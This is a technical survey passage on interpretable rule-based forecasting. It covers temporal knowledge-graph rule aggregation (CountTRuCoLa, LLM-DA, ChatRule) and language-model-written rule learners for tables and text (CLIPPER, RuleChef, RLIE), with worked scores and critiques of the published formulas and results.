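Often several rules predict the same candidate. One option is to use only the highest confidence. Another is noisy-or, which treats each rule as an independent chance of being right. For rules with confidences $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the combined score is

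$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - s_i).$$

*On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three rules predict that Anna will work for Google. The first relies on her internship there (0.64), the second on her university being in the same place as Google (0.44), and the third on the university cooperating with Google (0.41). Noisy-or combines these confidences into 1 − 0.36 × 0.56 × 0.59 = 0.88. But a company is more likely to cooperate with a nearby university, so the last two rules partly repeat the same evidence, and 0.88 is probably too high.

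CountTRuCoLa reduces this double counting by sorting the rules by confidence and giving each successive rule less weight. With its ICEWS14 settings, it uses at most ten rules and multiplies the second confidence by 0.8, the third by 0.8², and so on. Gastinger and colleagues compared the average score of the top candidate with how often that candidate was correct.

| Method on ICEWS14 | Average top score | Top candidate correct |
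|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence only | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Noisy-or, up to 100 rules | 56.6% | 34.0% |
| Noisy-or, up to 10 rules | 51.3% | 35.6% |
| Noisy-or, up to 10 rules, with decreasing weights | 42.2% | 35.9% |

The decreasing weights gave the most accurate forecasts, but even this readable calculation is overconfident, with scores about six points too high on average.

### Two real forecasts

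In one of the paper's examples, the query is whom François Hollande consulted on day 351 of ICEWS14. Five rules supported CountTRuCoLa's top answer, Merkel, which was correct.

| Evidence | Confidence | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel expressed an intent to cooperate with Hollande one day earlier | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Hollande expressed an intent to cooperate with Merkel one day earlier | 0.40 | 0.32 |
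| Hollande often consults Merkel | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Hollande consulted Merkel four days earlier | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Merkel consulted Hollande four days earlier | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The final score is 1 − 0.59 × 0.68 × 0.89 × 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.68. Ordinary noisy-or would give 0.78. The first two rows may well record the same exchange from both sides. If so, even the 0.68 score counts that exchange almost twice.

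An auditor can also work out the effect of a correction. If the records of cooperation between the two leaders turned out to be coding errors, deleting them would remove the first two rules and lower Merkel's score to 0.32. The learning process has some randomness, but over five complete runs on ICEWS14 the MRR stayed between 44.97 and 45.00.

The query (Alexis T., Consult, ?, 334) had much less evidence. The main rule had a confidence of 0.17 and relied on a single fact from four time steps earlier. The correct answer's final score was about 0.22, so the other rules combined raised the score no more than a single rule with a confidence of 0.06 would have. RE-GCN, a neural model that processes the past graphs in sequence, ranked the correct answer eighth.

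An auditor can check the forecast for Alexis T. by looking at that one fact and the record of that one rule. The low score also indicates that the evidence was weak. RE-GCN gives no rule or list of facts with its ranking, so an auditor can see that it missed the answer but not why. One query doesn't show which system forecasts better overall.

### Results on nine datasets

Gastinger and colleagues compared CountTRuCoLa with neural and rule-based models, the recurrency baseline, and EdgeBank, a simpler method that repeats past pairs of entities without considering the relation. The table shows MRR. Methods failed if they ran out of memory or took more than seven days. TempValid, which builds on TLogic's rules, also stopped with software errors on three datasets.

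| Dataset | CountTRuCoLa | Best other method | Methods that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 90.9 | 90.9 (recurrency baseline) | None |
| smallpedia | 64.4 | 61.2 (CEN) | Memory: TempValid |
| icews | 21.4 | 21.1 (recurrency baseline) | Memory: CognTKE, DiMNet. Error: TempValid |
| wikidata | 60.9 | 53.5 (EdgeBank) | Memory: CognTKE, DiMNet, RE-GCN, CEN. Time: TLogic, recurrency baseline. Error: TempValid |
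| GDELT | 23.8 | 24.5 (recurrency baseline) | Memory: CognTKE, TempValid |
| WIKI | 82.7 | 83.2 (CognTKE) | Time: TempValid |
| ICEWS14 | 45.0 | 46.1 (CognTKE) | None |
| ICEWS18 | 32.8 | 35.2 (CognTKE) | Time: TempValid |
| polecat | 25.6 | 28.7 (CognTKE) | Memory: DiMNet. Error: TempValid |

CountTRuCoLa had the best MRR on four datasets, including a tie on YAGO. Only its result on smallpedia is a clear win over strong competition, because its lead on icews is small and EdgeBank was the only other method with a result on wikidata. The neural model CognTKE produced results on six datasets and beat CountTRuCoLa on four of them, but scored 11 points lower on smallpedia. On ICEWS14, CountTRuCoLa came third, ahead of the neural model TiRGN (44.0).

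CountTRuCoLa's ranking depends heavily on which models it is compared with. An earlier version of the paper, which did not include CognTKE, reported that CountTRuCoLa had the best MRR on seven of the nine datasets. DiMNet, another neural model, scored 45.7 on ICEWS14 according to its developers, but only 41.4 when Gastinger and colleagues ran the published code. If the developers' figure is right, CountTRuCoLa drops to fourth place on that dataset.

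Still, a system whose forecasts can all be recalculated by hand comes close to the best neural model on ICEWS14, and it runs without a GPU. It took about 14 minutes on ICEWS14 and a little over three days on icews, the slowest of the nine datasets.

### Limits of the rules

A rule with one fact in its body can't express a combination of events, such as a visit followed by a dispute with a third country. When Gastinger and colleagues restricted TLogic to one-fact rules, its MRR on ICEWS14 fell from 42.5 to 40.7, but it hardly changed on YAGO or GDELT. Longer rules would therefore probably help with some political events, but also increase running times and make explanations harder to follow.

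A rule set can also be too large for an auditor to read and approve as a whole. CountTRuCoLa learned more than a million rules on ICEWS18. An auditor can still check individual forecasts, because each uses at most ten rules.

The CountTRuCoLa paper includes no user study, so it is unknown whether seeing the rules helps people spot bad forecasts. Han and colleagues surveyed 53 people about xERTE, which displays the past facts it gave most attention to, and found that this evidence matched human understanding. However, the survey tested only whether the explanations were plausible. xERTE computes its attention scores from learned vectors, so a reader can see which facts received weight but not why. CountTRuCoLa's explanations are faithful whether or not people find them plausible, because the printed rules produce the score.

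A faithful rule can still mislead readers about causes, because it records only which events tend to follow others. Merkel's telephone call to Obama may have led to the consultation, or the same crisis may have prompted both. The difference matters little for forecasting, but a diplomat who arranged more calls might not get more consultations.

In GDELT, which is built from news reports, the fact that Iran criticised Pakistan appears eight times within 31 hours, probably because many outlets covered one event. A rule that predicts a ninth appearance is predicting news coverage. Gastinger and colleagues think CountTRuCoLa scored below the recurrency baseline on GDELT because it does not separate these bursts of coverage well from slower patterns, such as one country criticising another after a military action. CountTRuCoLa's result on GDELT also depends heavily on tuning. With default settings,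 its MRR falls from 23.8 to 20.3, below TiRGN's 21.7.

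## Language models that write rules for knowledge graphs

Rule learners such as TLogic propose only the patterns they happen to find while searching a graph. ICEWS14 alone has 230 relations, which gives about 12 million combinations of one head relation and two body relations. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about visits, negotiations and agreements, so it may be good at predicting which combinations are worth checking.

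Some systems therefore use the language model to suggest rules, weight each rule using the recorded facts, and apply the rules with a symbolic reasoner. In principle this solves much of the audit problem, because the language model can influence a forecast only through a list of rules that anyone can read and test.

### ChatRule

*ChatRule* (Luo, Ju and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for static knowledge graphs, whose facts have no dates. To find rules about grandmothers, for example, ChatRule first looks for short chains of facts linking known grandmothers to their grandchildren, such as "Alice is the mother of Bob, and Bob is the father of Charlie". It replaces the names with variables, puts 50 of the resulting patterns in a prompt and asks ChatGPT for as many important rules as possible. It does this ten times with different patterns. For a graph of family relationships, this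 produced 1,200 rules and cost $0.88.

Some of the rules are nonsense. For example, ChatGPT proposed that if X is the husband of Z and Z is the brother of Y, then X is the husband of Y. ChatRule uses the recorded facts to detect such mistakes, mainly by measuring each rule's confidence.

In one example, the rule is that people play for the clubs they are affiliated with. A small graph shows that Alex is affiliated with Clubs 1 and 2 and Bob with Club 3, but the only playing record it contains is Alex's for Club 1. The rule holds in one of three cases, so its confidence is 1/3. But the graph doesn't list any club that Bob plays for, and that record may be missing. A variant called PCA confidence therefore leaves Bob out and gives 1/2.

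Scoring the rules with PCA confidence, rather than using them without scores, raised ChatRule's MRR (still multiplied by 100) from 75.6 to 90.6 on the family graph and from 41.3 to 78.0 on a graph of medical concepts. A more capable language model doesn't necessarily improve the results. In a separate comparison on the family graph, GPT-4's rules gave an MRR of 80.3 and ChatGPT's gave 84.9, perhaps because larger models tended to propose fewer rules.

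### Why a rule was proposed and whether it holds

One of ChatRule's rules is that if X's child is a politician in some place, X is a politician there too. The rule held in 720 recorded cases and has a PCA confidence of 0.86. Luo and colleagues explain it by saying that children tend to inherit their parents' political position, but the rule infers the parent's position from the child's, so an auditor can confirm the count without accepting the explanation.

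The auditor can't find out why ChatGPT proposed the rule. The model may have extended a pattern in the prompt, or repeated something about political families from its training text. For most purposes the reason doesn't matter, because the rule's track record is the same either way.

Counting can test only the rules the language model proposed, so it doesn't reveal which useful rules the model left out. TLogic also misses rules, but through random sampling that an auditor can inspect and repeat. The language model may also benefit from hindsight. A model from 2024 was probably trained on text about the events of 2014, so it may propose rules that fit those events better than anything a forecaster could have written at the time. Using rules without names limits this advantage, but only a test on events after the model's training data ended would exclude it.

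### How LLM-DA works

LLM-DA, by Wang and colleagues, extends the approach to temporal graphs. Like TLogic, it starts with random walks through earlier facts. The walks are supposed to favour recent facts, but the printed formula favours older ones. It gives a fact at time $t$ the weight $e^{-\lambda(t-T)}$, where $T$ is the current time. With LLM-DA's setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, a fact from today has a weight of 1 and a fact from ten days ago has a weight of 2.7. The intended weight is presumably $e^{-\lambda(T-t)}$, which gives the older fact a weight of 0.37.

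LLM-DA then narrows the relations that a rule can use. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns the name of each relation into a vector, and LLM-DA keeps the relations whose vectors are most similar to the head's. For the head "president of", these might include "occupation of" and "politician of". This keeps the prompt short, but it may leave out a relation that predicts agreements without resembling them in meaning.

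ChatGPT receives the sampled rules and the chosen relations and writes new rules. One example rule in the prompt is that if X negotiates with Y, X will later cooperate economically with Y. ChatGPT's instructions are to think step by step but return only the rules, without explanations, so an auditor doesn't get even a plausible account of why ChatGPT chose them.

Political behaviour changes, so a rule that once worked may later fail. LLM-DA tests its rules on newer facts and sends the worst ones back to ChatGPT to rewrite, along with patterns sampled from those facts. It repeats this five times. In one of the prompt's examples, "if Y investigated X, Y will give X humanitarian aid" becomes "if Y gave X aid, Y will give X humanitarian aid". Other examples are less helpful. The prompt presents two rules about visits as high-quality, but both use a fact from the same time step as the visit they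 predict, even though the prompt requires earlier facts.

### Confidence, the right way up

Confidence determines which rules LLM-DA rewrites and which it uses. Wang and colleagues define it correctly in words, but their printed formula inverts the fraction, dividing the number of cases where the body held by the number where both the body and the head held. For the earlier rule about visits, it would give 40/30, or 1.33, instead of 0.75. A rule that was right once in 40 cases would score 40. The program almost certainly uses the correct version, because LLM-DA rewrites rules with a confidence below 0.01, and the inverted fraction can never fall below 1.

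The threshold is very low even with the correct fraction. LLM-DA also uses 0.01 as the minimum confidence for making forecasts, so a rule that has been wrong 98% of the time can still be used.

### How LLM-DA scores a candidate

For each candidate $o$, LLM-DA adds up a contribution from every match between a rule and the recorded facts:

$$\text{score}_{\text{rules}}(o) = \sum_{\text{matches}} \left(\text{conf} + e^{-\lambda(t_q - t_o)}\right),$$

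where $t_q$ is the date of the query and $t_o$ is the date of the matching evidence. A recent match can therefore contribute almost 1 even if the rule is hardly ever right.

Suppose Norland criticised Ostia on 15 June and again on 16 June, and a rule with a confidence of 0.02 predicts agreements from criticism. For a query about 20 June, the two matches give Ostia (0.02 + 0.61) + (0.02 + 0.67) = 1.32. Sudmark's visit on 12 June gives Sudmark only 0.75 + 0.45 = 1.20. Ostia scores higher because of a rule that is nearly always wrong, which an auditor could discover by recomputing the scores.

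The final score is harder to check, because LLM-DA mixes in the output of a neural graph model, either RE-GCN or TiRGN:

$$\text{score}(o) = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{rules}}(o) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{graph}}(o).$$

The rule weight $\alpha$ is 0.9 on ICEWS14 and 0.8 on ICEWS05-15, a larger graph of political events. These weights don't measure the rules' share of each decision, because the graph score is a product of learned vectors and the formula doesn't put it on the same scale as the rule score. If TiRGN gave Sudmark 8 and Ostia 4, Sudmark would win by 1.88 to 1.59, even though Ostia had the higher rule score. A candidate that no rule predicts gets a rule score of zero, so its rank depends entirely on the neural model.

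LLM-DA's forecasts are therefore only partly traceable. An operator could save both scores and flag every query where the neural model changed the top answer, because the rules would be a misleading explanation for those answers.

With $\alpha$ at 1, the neural model has no influence and an auditor can trace the whole ranking. Wang and colleagues report in an appendix that MRR is lower at this setting, partly because the rules find no matching candidates for a few queries. They plot the result but give no exact score for this version, which would be the easiest to audit.

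### Where the gain comes from

The table shows the published MRR on ICEWS14. All the LLM-DA versions include TiRGN.

| System | MRR |
|---|---|
| TLogic | 39.0 |
| TiRGN alone | 44.1 |
| LLM-DA, rules from training data | 45.0 |
| LLM-DA, rules from validation data | 45.4 |
| LLM-DA, rules from both | 45.7 |
| LLM-DA, rules from both, with rewriting | 47.1 |

These were strong results in 2024, but the reported lead over TLogic is probably overstated. Gastinger and colleagues later measured TLogic at 42.5 on this dataset. Their CountTRuCoLa, which uses neither a language model nor a neural network, reached 45.0, the same as LLM-DA with rules from the training data. The scores come from different papers, but TiRGN has almost the same score in both, so the comparison is probably reasonable.

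Most of LLM-DA's gain over TiRGN depends on the validation data. Researchers normally split a dataset by date into training, validation and test facts, and use the validation facts only to choose settings. Wang and colleagues treat them as "current" data that LLM-DA can learn from. Of the 3.0 points LLM-DA gained over TiRGN, 0.9 came with training data alone and 2.1 came after adding the validation data. On ICEWS05-15, training data alone accounted for 0.8 of the 2.6 points gained.

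Using the validation facts is fair because a real forecaster would have them by the time of the test period. Recent facts also seem especially useful, since rules from the validation set did slightly better than rules from the training set, which is about nine times as large. But the paper doesn't include a version of TiRGN or TLogic that learned from the same newer facts, so some of the advantage may come from the data rather than the method. Using the validation facts for rules also leaves no separate data for choosing $\alpha$, and Wang and colleagues don't state which facts they used to choose it.

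The experiments also don't show how much of the 47.1 depends on ChatGPT. A useful control would leave out the rules ChatGPT added, rescore the rules from the random walks on the newer facts, and combine them with TiRGN.

In Wang and colleagues' example of a successful rewrite, rescoring the old rules on newer facts might have been enough to improve the forecast. The query is whom China consulted on 5 December 2014, and the correct answer, Japan, rose from fifth place to first after the rewriting stage. But the same five rules are listed before and after that stage, in a different order. The rule that rose to the top predicts that X will consult Y if some Z appeals to X and then expresses an intent to meet Y. The example doesn't identify Z or give the dates of the matching facts, which an auditor would need to check the forecast.

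### When the language model judges the rules

*LLM-DR* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules with a diffusion model, a network that generates new examples by gradually removing random noise. These rules are similar to those already found in the data. GPT-3.5 then classifies each one as plausible or implausible.

They argue that counting recorded cases can misjudge a rule, because a sensible rule may have few cases in an incomplete graph and a senseless one may have many by coincidence. Their example of a senseless rule is a frequent pattern in ICEWS in which X investigates Z, Z appeals to Y for economic aid, and X then criticises Y.

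LLM-DR scores the remaining rules by how similar their heads and bodies are in meaning, using vectors from another small language model, BERT. This loses the main advantage of confidence, which is that it measures a rule's success rate. The similarity scores also don't separate good rules from bad ones very clearly. In two of the published examples, a rule that GPT-3.5 rated plausible scored 0.724 and one it rated implausible scored 0.713.

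LLM-DR's reported MRR on ICEWS14 was 50.5. Removing GPT-3.5's plausibility check lowered it to 48.8, and removing the diffusion model's rules lowered it to 43.8. When a language model proposed the new rules instead, the score was 46.6. This is some evidence that a language model can propose useful rules, though the diffusion model did better. Chen and colleagues don't report a version that scored rules by counting, so it is unclear whether similarity improved on confidence. They also don't explain how LLM-DR combines several rules that support the same candidate, so an auditor couldn't recalculate a forecast from the paper.

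The similar names LLM-DA and LLM-DR have caused confusion. In *Negative-Aware Diffusion Process for Temporal Knowledge Graph Extrapolation*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) compare their neural model, NADEx, with a system they call LLM-DR but attribute to "Wang et al., 2024". They describe it as continuously refining its rules, which fits LLM-DA, but the scores they report are LLM-DR's.

| ICEWS14 | Hits@1 | Hits@3 | Hits@10 |
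|---|---|---|---|
| Printed by Gan and colleagues | 40.6% | 55.8% | 67.0% |
| LLM-DR, original paper | 40.6% | 55.8% | 67.0% |
| LLM-DA, original paper | 36.9% | 52.6% | 67.1% |

Reading the printed row as LLM-DA's result overstates its Hits@1 by 3.7 percentage points. NADEx reached an MRR of 49.0 on ICEWS14, so by 2026 a neural model without a language model had also surpassed LLM-DA's 47.1.

### Edited evidence and written explanations

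Other recent systems use language models without producing general rules. IGETR, the system in *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, first uses a neural graph model to find 30 chains of facts for each query. DeepSeek-V3 then keeps, removes or revises the steps in each chain, and a second neural network scores the results.

The editing could create a serious problem for an audit because a revised step doesn't have to be a fact in the graph. It only has to use an entity and a relation that exist somewhere in the graph, keep the original entity's type and fit the order of dates. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore change "Norland criticised Ostia" to "Norland negotiated with Ostia" even if no such negotiation is on record. An auditor would have to compare every step with the original data.

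IGETR's Hits@1 on ICEWS14 was 35.7%, the best in its paper's comparison. That comparison didn't include LLM-DA, which had reported 36.9%. The two papers' results may not be directly comparable, because TiRGN's Hits@1 was 31.3% in the IGETR paper and 34.1% in the LLM-DA paper.

Wang's TEPCA, from October 2026, retrieves chains of dated facts and gives them to a fine-tuned language model, which produces the answer. An auditor can read the retrieved facts, but the model doesn't output a rule that leads from them to the answer. A gate also turns some of the parameters added in fine-tuning on or off, partly according to the date, so the model may process the same facts differently if the date changes.

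Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to write explanations instead. Their benchmark gives a model a possible future event and some chains of earlier facts, and the model must answer yes, no or unsure and explain its answer. Their system, GETER, also converts the chains into a vector and adds it to the prompt. An auditor can't read this vector, and the explanation may not reflect its influence.

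The benchmark scores each explanation by its similarity to a reference text from GPT-4o. To produce these references, Jiang and colleagues started from a template that already contained the correct prediction and used GPT-4o to turn it into a clearer and more convincing explanation, partly because some of the chains didn't adequately justify the event. The references therefore don't record how anyone made a forecast, and a model can score well by making weak evidence sound persuasive.

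## Language models that write rules for tables and text

Rules for tables and text can be short computer programs, whereas rules for a knowledge graph can only combine relations that the graph already contains. Language models are good at writing these programs. A program can test whether a customer has a monthly contract, or search a clinic note for a number followed by "-year-old". Once the model has written the program, anyone can run it without the model.

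### How CLIPPER learns a rule

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a modified version of SLIPPER, a rule learner that co-author William Cohen published with Yoram Singer in 1999. SLIPPER finds each rule by a mechanical search, adding conditions such as "aged 30 or over" one at a time and then pruning the result. CLIPPER instead uses a language model to write each rule and keeps nearly everything else the same.

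Both systems sort examples into two classes and give every training example an importance, which changes as they learn. In each round, CLIPPER does the following:

1. It draws up to 100 training examples, favouring those with high importance.
2. It shows them to the model with their labels and asks for one rule, written as a Python function.
3. It runs the function on all the training examples.
4. It keeps the rule if it separates the classes well enough, and gives it a weight.
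5. It changes the importance of the examples and starts again.

The weight depends on $p$, the total importance of the positive examples that the rule covers, and $q$, the total for the negative examples it covers by mistake:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents a division by zero.

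One published log covers a round on a phone company's records, where the task is to predict which customers will cancel. Judging by its numbers, 76 of the 250 training customers cancelled and 174 stayed. Before the first rule, CLIPPER sets a default that favours the more common class, customers who stayed, with a weight of ½ ln(0.306/0.698) = −0.41. It then gives each customer who cancelled an importance of 0.0066 and each who stayed 0.0029, so that each group has about half the total.

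The model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model that Kumar and colleagues used for most of their experiments. Slightly simplified, it returned this rule:

```
if internet == "Fiber optic" and contract == "Month-to-month" \
        and payment == "Electronic check":
    return True   # this customer will cancel
```

The rule covers 31 customers who cancelled and 15 who stayed, so $p$ is 0.204 and $q$ is 0.043. The rule's weight is therefore ½ ln(0.206/0.045) = 0.76.

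To classify a customer, CLIPPER adds the default to the weights of all matching rules, and predicts a cancellation if the total is above zero. With only this rule, a customer who matches it scores 0.76 − 0.41 = 0.35, and everyone else scores −0.41. That gives 60 mistakes on the training customers (45 missed cancellations and 15 false alarms), compared with 76 for predicting that everyone stays.

CLIPPER then multiplies the importance of the 31 correctly covered customers by 0.47 and the importance of the 15 false alarms by 2.1. The next sample is therefore more likely to include the false alarms and the 45 cancellations that the rule missed, and the model uses that sample to write its next rule.

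The log also lists five versions of the rule that the model tested before it chose one. SLIPPER's search objective is roughly to maximise $\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}$. On that measure, a condition about paperless billing would have scored slightly higher than the one about electronic cheques (0.254 against 0.243). The log does not include a reason for the model's choice. As with ChatRule, an auditor can check exactly what the rule does without knowing why the model wrote it.

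### Results on tables

Kumar and colleagues compared the two systems on eight tables that researchers often use to study interpretable models. The tasks included predicting strokes, reoffending and loan repayment. One table was too small for the larger training sets, so most of the averages cover the other seven.

When SLIPPER's search was also limited to samples of 100 examples, CLIPPER had a lower average error at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training rows, for example, CLIPPER's error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. Only the method of writing rules differed, so this is good evidence that the language model wrote better rules from the same information.

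SLIPPER doesn't normally work from samples, though. The table compares its normal version with two versions of CLIPPER. In both CLIPPER versions, the model could use a tool that returned $p$ and $q$ for any condition it tested.

| Training rows | SLIPPER, all rows | CLIPPER, one rule at a time | CLIPPER's model, all rules at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.2% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
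| 600 | 22.4% | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.0% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 21.3% | 22.2% | 24.2% |

CLIPPER did better than SLIPPER with little data but worse with more. Showing the model more examples at once didn't help. On a separate set of tables, raising the sample from 100 to 400 slightly increased the error, perhaps because the model estimates statistics less accurately from a longer list.

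Giving the model the statistics directly worked better. When the prompt included the best single condition for each column, CLIPPER beat full-strength SLIPPER at eight of the nine sizes, and SLIPPER was ahead only at 2,000 rows (21.3% to 21.6%). But SLIPPER's search produced those conditions, so this version of CLIPPER is partly a symbolic learner.

The last column of the table shows the error when the model was asked for a complete set of rules at once. The error hardly improved with more data, and at 1,200 rows it was 2.4 points higher than when the model was asked for one rule at a time. Asking repeatedly seems to matter more than the exact method of reweighting. Kumar and colleagues also tried removing the examples each rule covered before asking for the next, and the model did about as well.

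The rule sets are short enough to read. Across the versions of CLIPPER and the training sizes, the median number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5. But some sets were much longer, and in one version with 2,000 training rows, they had anywhere from 1 to 74 rules.

### Results on text

A language model has a bigger advantage with text than with tables, because it has already learned what words mean. It can put "awful" and "dreadful" in the same rule even if only one of them appears in the training examples.

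The test used five sets of short texts, two of spam and three of customer or film reviews. With 750 training examples, SLIPPER, which only tests for the presence of particular words, had an average error of 26.0%. CLIPPER's average error was 16.4% under the same restriction and 14.8% when it could search the raw text with regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns.

Part of that gap comes from SLIPPER's failure on one dataset, YouTube spam, where its error rose from 22.5% with 200 examples to 34.0% with 750. A decision-tree method reached 6.6% on that dataset, which also beat CLIPPER's 8.3%. CLIPPER still had a large advantage over SLIPPER on the other four datasets. On Amazon reviews, for instance, its error was 19.2% and SLIPPER's was 29.0%.

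These datasets have been public for years, so Gemini may have seen the texts and labels in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts, labeled by whether the study used machine learning, whose labels appeared after Gemini's training data ended. With 750 examples, CLIPPER had an error rate of 6.9% on the raw text and SLIPPER had 8.4%. When CLIPPER could test only for words, which made the conditions equal, its error rate rose to 9.0% and it lost its advantage, though it was still ahead with 50 to 400 examples. This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that the gap of almost ten points on the older datasets may not carry over to new tasks.

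### What the model already knew

To measure how much CLIPPER relies on background knowledge when working with tables, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of the datasets, columns, classes and categories with meaningless codes. With 250 training rows, the average error across all eight tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

That change is small, but so was CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER, which had an error of 23.1% on the same tables and does not use the meaning of column names in its search. Without the names, CLIPPER did slightly worse than SLIPPER, so at this size its whole advantage seems to come from the meaning of the column names.

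The effect varied between tables. Error rose by 3.3 points for drinking water, 2.7 for phone customers and 2.5 for reoffending. It fell by 2.2 points for the table on college attendance, so the model's prior assumptions may have made it less accurate there.

The model's background knowledge could be general, such as the fact that customers on monthly contracts can leave easily, or it could be memorised from published analyses of this table. The memorisation probe described earlier suggested that Claude had memorised other textbook data. Hiding the names interferes with both kinds of knowledge, so the experiment can't separate them. General knowledge about customers would still help a company that uses CLIPPER on its own records, but memorised details of a public dataset would not.

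### Rules that return a value

The same method can write rules that extract a value from a document. Kumar and colleagues tested this on patient notes with ten kinds of value, including age, weight and sodium level. Each rule returns a value or nothing. If the rules disagree, CLIPPER adds up the weights of the rules that returned each value and chooses the value with the largest total.

For comparison, the researchers worked with Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model at the time, to write a set of regular expressions by hand. These reached an F1 of 95.3, while CLIPPER reached 93.7 with the much weaker Flash-Lite model. F1 combines precision, the share of returned values that are correct, with recall, the share of requested values that the rules find. CLIPPER got every requested value right in 87.0% of cases, compared with 91.0% for the handwritten expressions.

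CLIPPER scored lower, at 90.8, when the model could write only regular expressions instead of Python. Python rules can calculate as well as search. For example, one rule from an earlier test found a platelet count of "233 k/μL" in a note and multiplied it by 1,000 to get the full number. This flexibility makes the rules longer, and the median field took about 80 lines of code in total, which a programmer can check but a doctor probably can't.

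### RuleChef and human corrections

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) prompts a language model to write a first set of rules and then to repair their mistakes. It runs the rules, groups the failures by type and sends the model a sample of them along with the current rules. It keeps a repair only if, on examples the model hasn't seen, F1 doesn't fall or precision improves.

That last check improved the results on the main task, which was to find personal information in court decisions. With a single request, the model's rules reached an F1 of 74.2 on dates, quantities and codes such as case numbers, but only 7.4 on people, organisations and other types defined by meaning. Repairing the rules without the check raised the second score to 38.2 but lowered the first to 63.2, because the model wrote patterns that fitted the failures it had just seen. With the check, the first score was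 83.5 and the second was 44.4.

RuleChef also records how often each rule was right on the unseen examples. When two rules with the same priority conflict, it uses the one with the higher Wilson lower bound, which is the low end of a confidence interval for the rule's true success rate. This corrects for small samples: at the usual 95% level, a rule that was right twice out of two scores about 0.34, and one that was right 95 times out of 100 scores about 0.89.

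People can correct the rules too. Kovács and colleagues read one set and found faults, including a rule for quantities that matched case numbers such as 1432/03. They wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three rules, and the model revised the set in 92 seconds.

| Type of information | Feedback given? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
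| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

This is much closer to correcting an error at its source than anything an auditor can do with a language model's parameters. But only the change for quantities is large. Scores vary by about three points between complete runs of RuleChef, so another round of the same feedback might not reproduce the smaller changes. The rules for demographic details also got worse, although nobody had criticised them. Editing the faulty pattern by hand can avoid some of these side effects, but anyone who asks a model to do it should retest the whole set.

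The two teams give very different impressions of how well RuleChef works. Both used 200 questions from bank customers, each belonging to one of five types. In Kovács and colleagues' test, RuleChef's rules answered 125 of the questions and got 122 right, for a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 61.0%. Kumar and colleagues ran RuleChef with the same settings but used Flash-Lite as the model, and found error rates between 34.9% and 39.7% when it had at least 100 training questions. CLIPPER's error rate was 8.0% with 200 training questions.

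Much of the contrast comes from the 75 questions that RuleChef's rules didn't answer. Kovács and colleagues intend the rules to be precise and to leave difficult cases to another system. Kumar and colleagues needed an answer to every question, so they assigned the most common type to the unanswered ones. If they had counted those questions as errors, RuleChef's error would have been 47–66%, compared with 39% in Kovács and colleagues' test. So RuleChef also seems to have done worse with the weaker model. It often replaced its first rules with one broad pattern for each type of question.

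A bank could reasonably choose either design. RuleChef can pass unanswered questions to a language model, but then more than a third of the answers would have no rule that the bank could show. CLIPPER's rules would cover every question but give more wrong answers.

### Rules that only a model can apply

Some useful rules are hard to write as code. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has language models write rules in ordinary English, such as "people are more likely to share tweets with stronger emotional language." No simple program can decide which of two tweets is more emotional, so RLIE uses a language model to apply each rule to each case. The model either chooses one of the two classes or marks the rule as not applicable.

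RLIE codes these verdicts as $z_j = 1$, $-1$ or $0$ and combines them by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j \beta_j z_j)}},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of rule $j$ and $b$ is a constant. It then shows the model the cases with the largest errors and asks for better rules, keeping at most ten.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving the rules back to the model and having it make the predictions. They tested this on six tasks, including detecting fake hotel reviews and predicting which of two headlines gets more clicks. The table shows the average accuracy across the six tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2.

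| How the system reached its answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the verdicts | 73.5% |
| Model given the rules | 70.8% |
| Model given the rules and their weights | 68.6% |
| Model given the rules, weights and the regression's answer | 71.7% |

The model did worse with the weights than with only the rules. Even when it was given the regression's answer, it was less accurate than the regression alone. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the regression was the most accurate in 13, tied for first in two and narrowly lost in three.

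The regression's stated confidence was also closer to its actual accuracy. On hotel reviews, the average gap between the two was 11 percentage points for the regression and 51 for the model given the rules. The model was better on only one task, detecting text written by AI.

So it is better to combine the verdicts with ordinary arithmetic, which an auditor can check by hand. The verdicts are still opaque. If the model decides that the second tweet is more emotional, explaining why raises all the problems of explaining a language model, and these recur for each rule. A new version of the model could also give different verdicts under the same rules. But the verdicts are narrow enough for a person to check some of them, which is easier than judging a whole prediction.

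A rule set's weights sometimes show that few of the model's judgements affect the prediction. One of RLIE's rule sets for headlines gives a weight of 0.039 to headlines that present a surprising outcome, 0.005 to relatable ones and zero to urgent ones. Leaving the constant aside, the second rule can never outweigh the first, so whenever the first rule applies, the prediction depends only on which headline the model rates as more surprising.

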